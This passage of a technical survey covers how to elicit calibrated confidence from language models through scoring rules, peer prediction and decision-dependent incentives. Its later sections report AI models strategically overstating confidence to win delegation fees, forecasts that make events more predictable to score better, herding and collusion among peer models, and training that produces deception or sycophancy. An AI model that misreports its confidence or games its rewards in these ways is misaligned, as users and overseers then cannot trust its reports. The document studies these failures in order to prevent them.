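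When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. To address this, they added a round of imitation training before reinforcement learning. They gave each sampled response a confidence label, which was the average of the model's success rate on the question and the response's correctness (1 or 0), and used equal numbers of examples for each label. They trained the model on the confidence labels for all the responses, but on the reasoning only for correct ones. This improved calibration and discrimination with five reinforcement learning methods, at comparable accuracy.

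If reports remain inexact, the choice between proper scores matters again, because they share an optimum but penalise overconfidence and underconfidence differently. The table gives the expected reward lost by reporting 90% or 50% when the true probability of a right answer is 70%, for rewards that Tan and colleagues order from most to least tolerant of overconfidence. All are scaled so that a right answer at full confidence earns 1 and a wrong one at zero confidence earns 0.

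| Reward | Loss for reporting 90% | Loss for reporting 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| f = c, g = c + ln(1 − c) | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The order reflects how each reward weights the abstention thresholds t. The Overconfidence-k rewards use weights proportional to (1 − t)/(1 + kt), which favour low thresholds. The Underconfidence-k rewards use weights proportional to (1 − t)/(1 + k(1 − t)), which shift weight toward high thresholds. Both become RLCR when k is 0.

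Suppose a model can't control its reports exactly, and they land 20 points above or below its target with equal chance. Under RLCR the best target is still 70%. Under the last reward in the table it is 60%, because a target of 70% would sometimes produce a report of 90%, which loses a lot of reward.

Tan and colleagues trained three small models and compared average confidence with accuracy. Overconfidence generally decreased in the predicted order. On BigMath, the correctness-only version of Qwen2.5-3B was the most overconfident, Overconfidence-1000 was slightly less so, and RLCR and the last reward gave good calibration. Tan and colleagues attribute the one exception, Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, to the many responses in an invalid format, which lowered measured accuracy.

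A designer who fears overconfidence doesn't have to choose the most severe reward. Underconfidence-4 lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on easy DeepMath problems by less than 4 percentage points, while that reward lowered it by 20.

### Training answers and confidence apart

Improving answers and improving calibration may also push the same parameters in opposite directions. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (ICML 2026) gives a proof for overconfident models that tend to be more confident when they are right. Training such a model for correctness makes its right answers more common, which raises its average confidence, but better calibration requires lowering it.

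For an underconfident model, the aims of improving accuracy and improving calibration agree. The proof also holds accuracy fixed when deriving how to improve calibration, although higher accuracy would itself narrow the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy. The result concerns the direction of a single update. RLCR's optimum still combines the best available answer with a truthful confidence report, so any conflict would occur during training, before the model reaches that optimum.

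A more concrete problem is that GRPO applies one advantage to the whole response. Suppose four answers are all wrong, three with 90% confidence and one with 20%. Under RLCR, the last answer's reward is 0.58 above the group's mean, so training reinforces the wrong answer together with its low confidence. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of group averages when rewards are graded. Its method never lets the subtracted average fall below the reward for a minimally correct answer, so a wrong response can't get a positive advantage just because the rest of its group scored worse.

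*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* instead uses two rewards at once. Correctness determines the update to the reasoning and answer, and a separate confidence reward determines the update to the stated number. The table shows averages for Qwen3-8B on five mathematics tests and three programming tests.

| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, programming | ECE, programming |
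|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 | 51.4% | 0.287 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 48.2% | 0.186 |
| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 0.128 | 51.5% | 0.175 |

The gain over RLCR was mostly in accuracy. When the researchers kept the new confidence reward but removed the separation, accuracy in mathematics fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This result supports their explanation better than the comparison with RLCR does.

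The confidence reward in these experiments was the improper one, based on the absolute gap between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. Dividing by the spread of rewards doesn't distort the incentive further, because the spread is the same whether a group's answers are all right or all wrong. With a squared gap, which is proper, the division could bring back the incentive to exaggerate.

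Damani and colleagues had less success when they trained confidence after the answers, so timing may matter. In the ablations of *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, training confidence on responses that the current model hadn't generated lowered accuracy to 56.3% and raised ECE to 0.223. By contrast, *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) treats the successes and failures from every stage of training as useful data for learning confidence.

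### Agents that act in many steps

An agent may take dozens of actions before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to state, with every action, the probability that the whole attempt would succeed, and scored all of those reports against the final outcome.

On recorded attempts at an online shopping task, RLOO reached an AUROC of 0.80 and 0.88 in two runs, compared with 0.61 and 0.68 for GRPO. PPO, which had to learn its estimate of expected reward from scratch, never produced readable confidence reports. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards in each group. Without that step, it differs from RLOO only by a constant factor, so the division is a plausible cause of the gap, though the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

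The choice of score seemed to matter less. Six rewards, including the improper absolute distance, gave AUROC values between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for the task reward alone. But AUROC depends only on the order of the reports, so a score that pushes 70% to 95% and 30% to 5% would do just as well on it.

Hathidara also trained the agent on live household tasks in a text-based simulation. Across four rewards, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of the drop came from the agent learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and always reporting 5.7% would give an ECE near zero. AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at recognising which attempts at the same task would fail.

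One of these rewards added 0.4c(1 − c) to the Brier score to keep reports away from 0 and 1. This moves the best report from p to (p + 0.2)/1.4, which is 18% when p is 5.7%. That may explain why ECE remained at 0.115 with this reward but fell to 0.054 with one that encouraged variation around the group's average confidence.

### A short checklist

- Run the algorithm on a toy problem with known probabilities before training a large model. If it learns to report 99% where the truth is 70%, look for a division by the spread, or for a filter that discards groups by correctness.
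- With a log score, clip the report rather than the score. Tan and colleagues suggest limiting reports to between 1/203 and 202/203. Ye and colleagues show that a floor on the score alone makes it improper: if the score treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%, a model that is 99.8% sure does best by reporting 100%.
- Estimate how often the answer key is wrong. If it mismarks 5% of answers at random, a model that is right 95% of the time earns most by reporting 90.5%. Noise is another reason to avoid the division, which *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found harmful when rewards were noisy and close together.
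- Count how often the model states each confidence value, before and during training. If it almost never goes below 50%, teach it to use the whole scale first.

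## Grading confidence without an answer key

The scores in the last two sections work only if someone eventually finds out whether the answer was right, and for many tasks nobody does. For example, a model may estimate the chance of an event decades away, or judge whether a patient would have done better on a different drug. A developer can leave such questions out of training, but they are often the ones where readers most need a truthful confidence report.

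Without an answer key, a grader usually collects several answers to the same question, from different models or from repeated samples of one model, and rewards those that match the others. Matching answers are more likely to be right if wrong answers tend to differ from one another, but this reward also gives models an incentive to predict the other answers and match them.

### Why paying for agreement leads to herding

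Take the yes-or-no question from the discussion of reputation. The prior for A is 0.8, signals are right 70% of the time, and the reporter's own signal points to B, so the reporter believes A with probability 0.63. A second reporter has an independent signal of the same quality and reports it honestly. That signal points to A with probability

0.63 × 0.7 + 0.37 × 0.3 = 0.55.

If a match earns 1 point, saying A earns 0.55 points on average and saying B earns 0.45, so the reporter says A, just as it would to protect its reputation. Under either incentive, honest reporting requires a prior for A between 0.3 and 0.7. Two reporters who always say A match every time, compared with 58% of the time for two honest reporters.

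The grader can remove this incentive by paying more for a match on a rarer answer. Honest reporters say A with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 and B with probability 0.38. Dividing the payment for each answer by its frequency gives

- for saying A: 0.55 / 0.62 = 0.89;
- for saying B: 0.45 / 0.38 = 1.18.

Now the reporter does best by saying B. After a signal for A, saying A earns 1.07 and saying B earns 0.89, so honesty is also best in that case. After a signal for B, the second reporter is still more likely to answer A, but B is more likely than usual, and the division rewards that increase.

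Dividing by fixed frequencies creates a new problem, because reporters who all say B would each earn 1/0.38 = 2.63, compared with an average of 1.11 for honest reporters. If the grader updates the frequencies to match the reports, the payment for unanimity falls to 1.

### Three peer-prediction mechanisms

In economics, peer prediction methods score a report against other people's reports in a way that makes honesty an equilibrium. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) turns each report into a forecast of another reporter's report and applies a proper scoring rule to that forecast. In the example, the grader treats "A" as a forecast that the other reporter will say A with probability 0.66, and "B" as a forecast that they will say A with probability 0.55. If the other reporter is honest, a reporter with a signal for B expects them to say A with probability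 0.55, so saying B gives the better expected score. The grader has to know the prior and the accuracy of the signals to calculate these forecasts.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed that requirement by asking each respondent for two things, an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The answer earns

log(share who gave it / average predicted share),

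where the average is geometric. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. An answer therefore earns more if it is more common than people predicted, even if few people gave it. Suppose B is right in the example and the population is large. Then 70% say B, but the average prediction for B is only 41%, so saying B earns log(0.70/0.41) = 0.53. If A is right, saying B earns −0.20. Honesty is an equilibrium if respondents share the same prior, their signals are independent given the truth, and there are enough of them.

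In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) pay two reporters for giving the same answer to a question, then subtract an amount based on how often their answers to different questions match. Someone who always says A gains nothing on average, because that answer matches the other reporter's answers equally often whether the questions are the same or different. Honesty is an equilibrium if the two reporters' signals on the same question are positively correlated and the questions are alike.

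The table applies each payment to the example. The scales differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Payment | Say A after a signal for B | Say B after a signal for B | Average if all are honest | If all say A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Agreement divided by fixed frequency | 0.89 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 1.61 |
| Miller and colleagues, Brier score | −0.259 | −0.247 | −0.233 | −0.115 |
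| Prelec, score for the answer | −0.17 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0 |

Unanimity remains an equilibrium under every rule in the table. Under the first three, it earns a higher reward than honesty, so reporters who learn from their rewards could converge on it. The last two give it no reward, but if every reporter states the opposite of their signal, they earn exactly what honest reporters earn.

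The requirement that questions be alike is a serious constraint for confidence reports. Let A mean "this answer is right" and B mean "this answer is wrong", and suppose half the questions come from a topic where 80% of a model's answers are right and half from a topic where 20% are right. Honest reporters then say A half the time overall. On the easier topic, a reporter with a signal for B earns 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05 by saying A and −0.05 by saying B. The scoring therefore rewards herding again, and the grader can avoid this only by comparing questions within a topic.

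### Language models as each other's peers

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used Prelec's score as the reward in GRPO. Each training prompt contained a true-or-false question and a user's opinion about it. SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, responded to each prompt 64 times, each time giving an answer and predicting the percentage of people who would say "true". The 64 responses served as the population, so training needed no answer key.

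On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy on prompts that included an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Training with an answer key reduced the share of changed answers about as much, to 5%. Of four other models, only Phi-3 improved significantly on this test, and only with one of two prompts. The researchers also chose Phi-3's checkpoint by hand, using the correct answers.

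Mytsyk and colleagues then varied the reward to see which part mattered. Rewarding agreement divided by the answer's frequency, with no predictions, reduced the changes by 15 percentage points. Two versions of a mechanism that rewards matching answers, but gives no extra reward for rare ones, produced no significant reduction. These results fit the theory, but rewarding only the predictions also reduced the changes by 14 points, which they can't explain. They ran each version once.

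When every response is sampled from one model, the private signals are draws from that model's own belief about the answer. They are independent given that belief, as the mathematics requires, but they carry information about the belief rather than about the world. Honesty therefore means matching the model's belief, even when it is wrong. If the model gives the same wrong answer in 90% of its samples, an honest group of samples also gives that answer 90% of the time. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward would preserve such an error.

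Using different models as judges might seem to solve this. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had three 7-billion-parameter models judge whether a fourth model's answers were correct. For each pair of judges, the grader puts their verdicts on a set of questions in a two-by-two table and computes its determinant, which is the product of the two agreement cells minus the product of the two disagreement cells. It does this for two sets of questions and multiplies the determinants, and the reward depends on the result. Over ten rounds, the method adjusts the judges' verdict probabilities without fine-tuning the models.

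The judges' majority vote reached 70.7% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative method, and 87.0% on a set of school science questions, compared with 78.0%. On GPQA it rose from 18.1% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The proof that honest reporting is best assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the truth. Chen and colleagues justify this by running the judges separately, but separate runs don't remove shared biases. In the running example, honest reporters have a determinant of 0.026. If half the answers were polished, two judges who both approved every polished answer and rejected every plain one would have a determinant of 0.25, regardless of which answers were correct.

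Different models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models with no publicly stated relationship gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and more accurate models shared more errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%.

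Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, scored whole written responses instead of verdicts. A small "expert" model estimates the probability of one model's response with and without seeing another model's response. The model whose response was shown is scored by the increase in log probability. If all the models share a prior, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium has a higher expected score.

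To test this as a training signal, they first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then used 120,000 pairs of responses to train it to prefer high-scoring responses over low-scoring ones. The responses came from four copies of the model, one of which was told to deceive. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge.

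The scores still depended on the peers and the subject matter. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the four participants were deceptive. Honest answers kept their advantage better with a smaller expert. Average scores rose with average accuracy across mathematics topics (a correlation of 0.80), but tended to fall as accuracy rose in general knowledge (−0.56). Qiu and colleagues leave collusion between models as an open problem.

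### Majority votes as a reward

A simpler method rewards each sampled answer for matching the most common answer in its group. It applies no correction to this reward, yet it often improves accuracy. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) tested it on 42 combinations of models and benchmarks and found an average gain of 20.4 percentage points. Using the paper's own graded measure of consensus as the reward, which can favour a correct minority, produced an average gain of 21.7 points.

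In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain why wrong votes do so little harm. Each update combines evidence from hundreds of questions, so errors specific to single questions largely cancel out. When they flipped 20% of correct labels at random, the expected direction of the update did not change. When they flipped the same share by a rule based on response length, the cosine between the new direction and the correct one fell to 0.29.

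Overconfidence is unlikely to cancel in this way. A model can earn the full reward by always giving the same answer, so training on majority votes encourages more concentrated answers on every question. Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same mathematics questions, one with majority votes and one with an answer key. At the start, the share of samples matching the majority was 9 percentage points higher than accuracy. The gap grew to 15 points with majority votes and stayed at 9 to 10 with the key. If we treat agreement as confidence, training on majority votes made the model more overconfident even as its accuracy rose.

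Single answers improved the most, gaining 24 points in accuracy with votes and 26 with the key. The accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, but to 84.5% with the key.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with two possible answers, taking a majority vote over more samples makes the correct label less likely whenever a single sample is right less than half the time. If each sample is right 40% of the time, the label is wrong 60% of the time with one sample and 79% of the time with fifteen.

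Agreement can also be a poor measure of confidence before any such training. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of its results on GPQA, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.41. GPT-4.1-mini's answers agreed less with one another but were slightly more accurate on the same questions.

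Teaching a model to report how well its sampled answers agree would carry these errors into its confidence reports, and might discard better information. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.96 and 0.94 for two models on 100 trivia questions. Agreement between an answer and three further samples had an AUROC of 0.77 and 0.79, and all three samples agreed with the wrong answer in 6 of the 17 errors.

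*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) used imitation training to try to teach Gemma 3 4B to state confidence based on its self-consistency. The planned version failed because a filter had removed the low-confidence examples, leaving almost no differences in confidence for the model to learn. Without the filter, AUROC reached 0.77, but the model had learned to sort answers into two groups rather than to report calibrated probabilities.

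### What truthful confidence requires

Under peer prediction, an honest answer reveals the reporter's signal, not their confidence. In the running example, the honest reporter says B while believing that A has probability 0.63. A grader can work out that belief from the answer, but only if they know the prior and the accuracy of signals.

Prelec's method asks for the probability that other respondents will give each answer, and its prediction score is best for a truthful report. If the other respondents are copies of the same model, this gives the probability that the model would repeat its own answer, which is close to the faithful uncertainty described at the start. That probability equals the chance of being right only if the model's agreement with itself is already calibrated, as it was for some models with only pretraining. Mytsyk and colleagues didn't measure whether their model's predictions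 matched how the group answered.

*Collective Revelation*, a paper on human experts, presents a mechanism that elicits truthful predictions without observing outcomes and gives better-informed experts more weight. Applying this mechanism to language models would still require peers with separate information.

A more direct approach is to score the model's confidence against a peer's verdict on its answer. Suppose the peer approves 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the answer has probability p = 0.7 of being right, the peer approves with probability 0.58, so a Brier score against the verdict makes 58% the best report. The grader can correct for this if it knows the peer's error rates. It subtracts 0.3 from the verdict (1 or 0) and divides by 0.4, which gives a target of 1.75 for approval and −0.75 for rejection. The average target is then exactly p, so the squared penalty makes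 the truthful report best. In this example, replacing the outcome in RLCR with this target changes the expected reward only by a constant, so RLCR still protects against deliberate failure.

The correction needs a sample of questions with known answers to measure the peer's error rates, and those rates must also hold for the answers in training. They won't hold if the peer shares the model's misconceptions. If the peer approves half of the model's wrong answers instead of 30%, the average target at p = 0.7 rises to 0.85, and the model is trained to report 85%. The peer must also stay fixed, because two models that train on each other's verdicts can end up approving everything.

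None of the language-model experiments above shows that a reward without an answer key produces truthful confidence. A developer who wants calibrated reports on uncheckable questions still needs some similar questions with known answers, at least to measure how often the peers are wrong on the same questions.

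## When the report decides whether the model is used

So far, we have assumed that a confidence report affects only the score. In practice, people and software also act on these reports. A company might let a coding agent change a program unsupervised only if the agent states at least 90% confidence. When the report determines whether anyone uses the answer, even a strictly proper score can reward a false report.

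### When only the chosen option gets a test

Suppose a model proposes two ways to repair a program. Given its information, the first has a 60% chance of working and the second has 10%. A developer asks for both probabilities, tries the repair with the higher one, and applies the Brier penalty to that report. If the model reports truthfully, the developer tries the first repair and the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the model reports 0% for the first and 10% for the second, the developer tries the second and the expected penalty falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The false report about the first repair is not penalized because the developer never tries that repair.

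Othman and Sandholm (2010) identified this problem and showed that if the decision maker always picks an option by a fixed rule, no score makes the truthful report strictly best. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Experts revise a shared forecast in turn, and each earns the amount by which their revision improves the forecast's score. The forecast currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports both beliefs truthfully, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she reports 1/3 for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar, and she expects to earn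 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

Chen and colleagues prove that a market of this kind gives experts the right incentive only if every option has some chance of being tried. The decision maker then divides the score for the option tried by the chance it had of being tried. In the repair example, the developer could try the less promising repair 5% of the time, dividing its penalty by 0.05 and the other repair's penalty by 0.95. The expected total penalty is the same as if the developer had tested both repairs. Reporting 0% for the first repair would raise that total from 0.33 to 0.69.

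Under this method, the developer must sometimes try a repair that will probably fail, and the large multiplier makes the scores noisy. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids random choices by scoring forecasts of something that the decision maker can observe whichever option is chosen. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses zero-sum competition between predictors. If two models have the same information and each earns its own score minus the other's, steering the developer toward an easily predicted option raises both scores equally, so neither model earns more. This reward depends on the difference between the scores, so it doesn't encourage exaggeration the way a prize for the best score does.

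A developer who needs only the best repair can use RLCR, a reward that gives a point for being right and subtracts the Brier penalty. A truthful report on the repair the developer tries earns p² on average, which is 0.36 for the first repair and 0.01 for the second. The model therefore earns the most when the developer tries the better repair. It can still report any lower number for the other repair without losing reward.

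This matters when developers train on records of use, which include outcomes only for answers that somebody accepted. The problem doesn't arise in training if the developer checks every answer, whatever its stated confidence.

### When the forecaster has a stake in the decision

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain. If the chance is high enough, she will move a ceremony from the park to a rented banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Everyone will see whether it rains, so the only problem is the forecaster's interest in the decision.

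Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecaster reports at least a 50% chance of rain, and the rental is worth 0.04 to the forecaster on the same scale as the Brier penalty. If he believes the chance of rain is 35%, reporting 50% raises his expected penalty by 0.15² = 0.0225, which is less than the 0.04 he gains. He does best by reporting 50% whenever his belief is between 30% and 50%, and by reporting his true belief otherwise.

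The mayor can restore honesty by deducting 0.04 from the forecaster's pay whenever she rents the hall. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty best is a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. If the mayor knows each of those gains only to within a range of width δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. The temptation to misreport is greatest near the mayor's threshold, where she is almost indifferent between the hall and the park, so small misreports there do her little harm.

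A company deciding whether to let an AI agent act may not control how the agent is scored, because someone else trained it. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) ask what the company can achieve by changing only its approval rule. In their main example, the company wants to approve actions with at least a 40% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent on the Brier scale. If the company approves every report of 40% or more, the agent gains by reporting 40% when the true chance is between 10% and 40%.

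The company can fix this by raising the approval threshold to 70%. Overstating the probability by 30 points carries a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09, exactly equal to the value of approval, so only agents with at least a 40% chance gain by claiming 70%. The company then approves the right actions even though many reports are false. Raising the probability of approval steadily from zero at a report of 55% to one at 70% works equally well, but a gentler slope causes some mistakes.

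The higher bar solves the company's problem but doesn't help a reader who wants the actual probability. Every agent with a chance between 40% and 70% reports 70%, so the reader can't tell these agents apart. Lovén and Tarkoma contrast this with a rule that approves each action with a probability equal to the reported confidence. Under the Brier score, that rule would raise every report by 4.5 points, capped at 100%, and a reader could subtract the excess. But the company would approve many poor actions and turn down many good ones.

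The right bar also depends on the value of approval. If approval were worth 0.16, agents with a 30% chance would clear the 70% bar. If it were worth more than 0.36, some agents below 40% would clear even a bar of 100%.

### When the forecast changes the event

A forecast can also influence the event it predicts. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the published probability is c, the actual probability becomes

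f(c) = c − 1.5(c − 0.1)(c − 0.6)(c − 0.9).

An honest forecast must match the probability of the event after the forecast is published. The three forecasts that do so are 10%, 60% and 90%. The table compares them with two inaccurate ones.

| Published probability | Actual probability | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
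| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

A forecaster scores best by predicting that a bank run is certain, because that prediction makes a run very likely. The expected penalty is low when the outcome is nearly settled, so a forecaster can improve its expected score by making events more predictable.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score fails to make honesty the best report in some case where the forecast influences the outcome. When there are two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a designer can choose a score that makes the best report as close to honest as they like. These scores are impractical because they penalize errors at some probabilities exponentially more than equal errors at others. With three or more outcomes, no score can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

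Whether a model learns to forecast honestly also depends on the training method. If each update treats the observed outcomes as fixed and moves the forecast toward them, training can settle on an honest forecast, although the starting point may determine which one. Reinforcement learning from live outcomes strengthens any forecast that scored well, even if it scored well by changing the event. Training on questions about the past avoids the problem because the forecasts can no longer affect the answers.

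An agent's forecast of its own success can affect whether it succeeds, since an agent that reports high confidence might get more time or computing power to finish the job. This problem is less relevant when a model states its confidence in a finished answer, because the report can't change whether that answer is right.

### The Confidence Game

In the examples above, the forecaster loses something by being inaccurate. A company that sells access to a model may earn the same fee whether an answer is right or wrong, so only the risk of losing the user's trust discourages it from misreporting confidence. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analyse a model with this kind of reward in *The Confidence Game*.

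A user has two tasks, one after the other. She can do each one herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay the model a fee and risk failure. Suppose she values success at 10 and her effort at 5, and the fee is 2. Delegating is better for her if 10p − 2 > 10 − 5, where p is the model's chance of success, so p must be above 70%.

Each task is either easy for the model, with a 90% chance of success, or hard, with a 30% chance. The model knows whether a task is easy or hard and reports "high" or "low" confidence. An honest model always reports truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever brings in the most fees. The user doesn't know whether her model is honest or strategic, or how able it is, meaning how often it finds a task easy. She learns whether the model can do a task only if she delegates it.

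Honest reporting can't last in this game. If the user believes that every "high" report is honest, she assumes that any failure after one was an easy task that went wrong, as 10% of easy tasks do, and she learns nothing about the model's honesty. A strategic model can therefore report "high" on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation. The false report also makes the model look more able, because more able models have more easy tasks.

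On the last task, a strategic model has no future fee to lose, so it reports "high" whether or not the task is easy. The user will still delegate if enough models are honest. If 60% of tasks are easy, she must believe there is at least a 25% chance that the model is honest.

On the first task, a strategic model weighs the current fee against the next one. It puts weight δ on the current fee and 1 − δ on the next, so a higher δ means less patience. The table shows how often the model overstates its confidence when the user delegates only after a "high" report. For simplicity, we assume the user knows that 60% of tasks are easy and is unsure only about whether the model is honest.

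| User's initial belief that the model is honest | Her trust if strategic models always report "high" | Hard tasks reported as "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | Too low to delegate | Makes no difference to the model |
| 25–29% | Lost even after a success | All if δ > 0.50, otherwise some |
| 29–65% | Lost after a failure | All if δ > 0.41, otherwise some |
| Above 65% | Survives a failure | All |

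Overstating confidence on a hard task earns the current fee, worth δ, but carries a 70% chance of failing the task and losing the next fee, worth 1 − δ. Overstating is therefore worth the risk when δ > 0.7(1 − δ), which gives the threshold of 0.41.

A more patient model still overstates its confidence some of the time. If it never did, the user would blame every failure on bad luck and a false report would again carry no penalty, but if it always did, a single failure would end her trust. When she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model is honest, it overstates its confidence on 43% of hard tasks, the rate at which one failure leaves her indifferent between delegating again and not. She then delegates again after some failures, just often enough that the model gains as much from a false report as from an honest one.

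Within this range, greater patience leads the user to forgive failures more often, but the rate of false reports stays at 43%. More trust raises the rate, which reaches 75% when she initially sees a 60% chance that the model is honest.

In other equilibria, the strategic model reports "low" on every easy task and "high" on some hard ones. This benefits the model only if the user treats "low" as at least as good a sign of an easy task as "high", which requires strategic models to outnumber honest ones. Honest models always report "high" on easy tasks, which limits how far the meanings of the two reports can reverse.

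These results assume that the game has two periods and that the user never delegates a task merely to learn about the model. They also exclude equilibria in which both the user and the model do worse on the last task than they could. Even if those equilibria were included, honest reporting could survive only where the report didn't affect the model's reward.

### How a language model played

Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the strategic role and told it the true probability of success for each task, so that any false report would come from the incentive rather than poor self-knowledge. They tested 100 combinations of the model's patience and the user's beliefs about its honesty and ability.

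The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it knew it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy ones. Where the theory predicts a "high" report on every hard task, the model reported "high" on 72% of them. Its estimates of its earnings implied a 68% chance that the user would delegate after a "high" report, although she was certain to. It also expected less than half of the next fee in cases where that fee was guaranteed. In 95% of cases, it chose the report with the higher payoff according to its own mistaken estimates.

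In 36 of the 100 combinations, the user's trust was too low for any report to affect the model's earnings. In at least 11 of these, the model still overstated its confidence on at least half of the hard tasks. The description of the game may therefore have encouraged high reports by itself.

In a second experiment, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its chance of being right. The researchers compared the confidence it stated when asked directly with the confidence it stated in the game.

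| Measure | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence on right answers minus wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The second row matters most to a user who must decide which answers to accept. The game raised the reports overall but also halved the difference between those for right and wrong answers, so she could not correct them by subtracting the same amount from each.

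Arghal and colleagues then calculated that a user who took the false reports in the first experiment at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from delegating to an honest model. Of that loss, 71% came from information missing from the reports, so even a user who knew exactly how the model reported would still lose about 48% of the possible gains. The share of the loss due to missing information rose with the user's trust, from 59% when she thought the model was unlikely to be honest to 95% when she was fairly sure it was. These figures describe a simulated user who follows Bayes' rule, and real people might respond differently.

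Greater ability reduced the harm but didn't remove it. If every model is strategic and users take reports at face value, users are better off doing all the work themselves unless more than 64% of models are the more able kind. Even if all models are more able, users lose 36% of the possible gains.

### Would training teach the same habit?

The incentive in these experiments came from a prompt. The experiments show that a language model will misreport a probability it could report accurately when its instructions give it a reason to, but they don't show that rewarding a model during training for being used would lead it to do the same in ordinary conversation.

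The theory suggests that such training would push models to overstate their confidence. If developers reward each response according to whether a user accepts it, the reward doesn't account for future trust. This corresponds to δ = 1, and the model then does best by reporting high confidence on every task, as long as high confidence wins acceptance. False "high" reports were common in the experiment even without such training, so the training would have many to reinforce.

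A developer could account for future trust by rewarding the model when the user returns the next month. That would discourage the most damaging exaggeration but wouldn't make honest reporting the best strategy, since strategic models in the game misreport however much weight they give to future rewards.

The direct evidence from training concerns behaviours other than misreporting confidence. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Williams and colleagues in which models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate users. *Moloch's Bargain* covers untruthfulness, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* covers agreement with the user. Like inflated confidence, manipulation and flattery can win approval for a wrong answer. But these studies don't establish how inaccurate stated probabilities become when acceptance is the reward.

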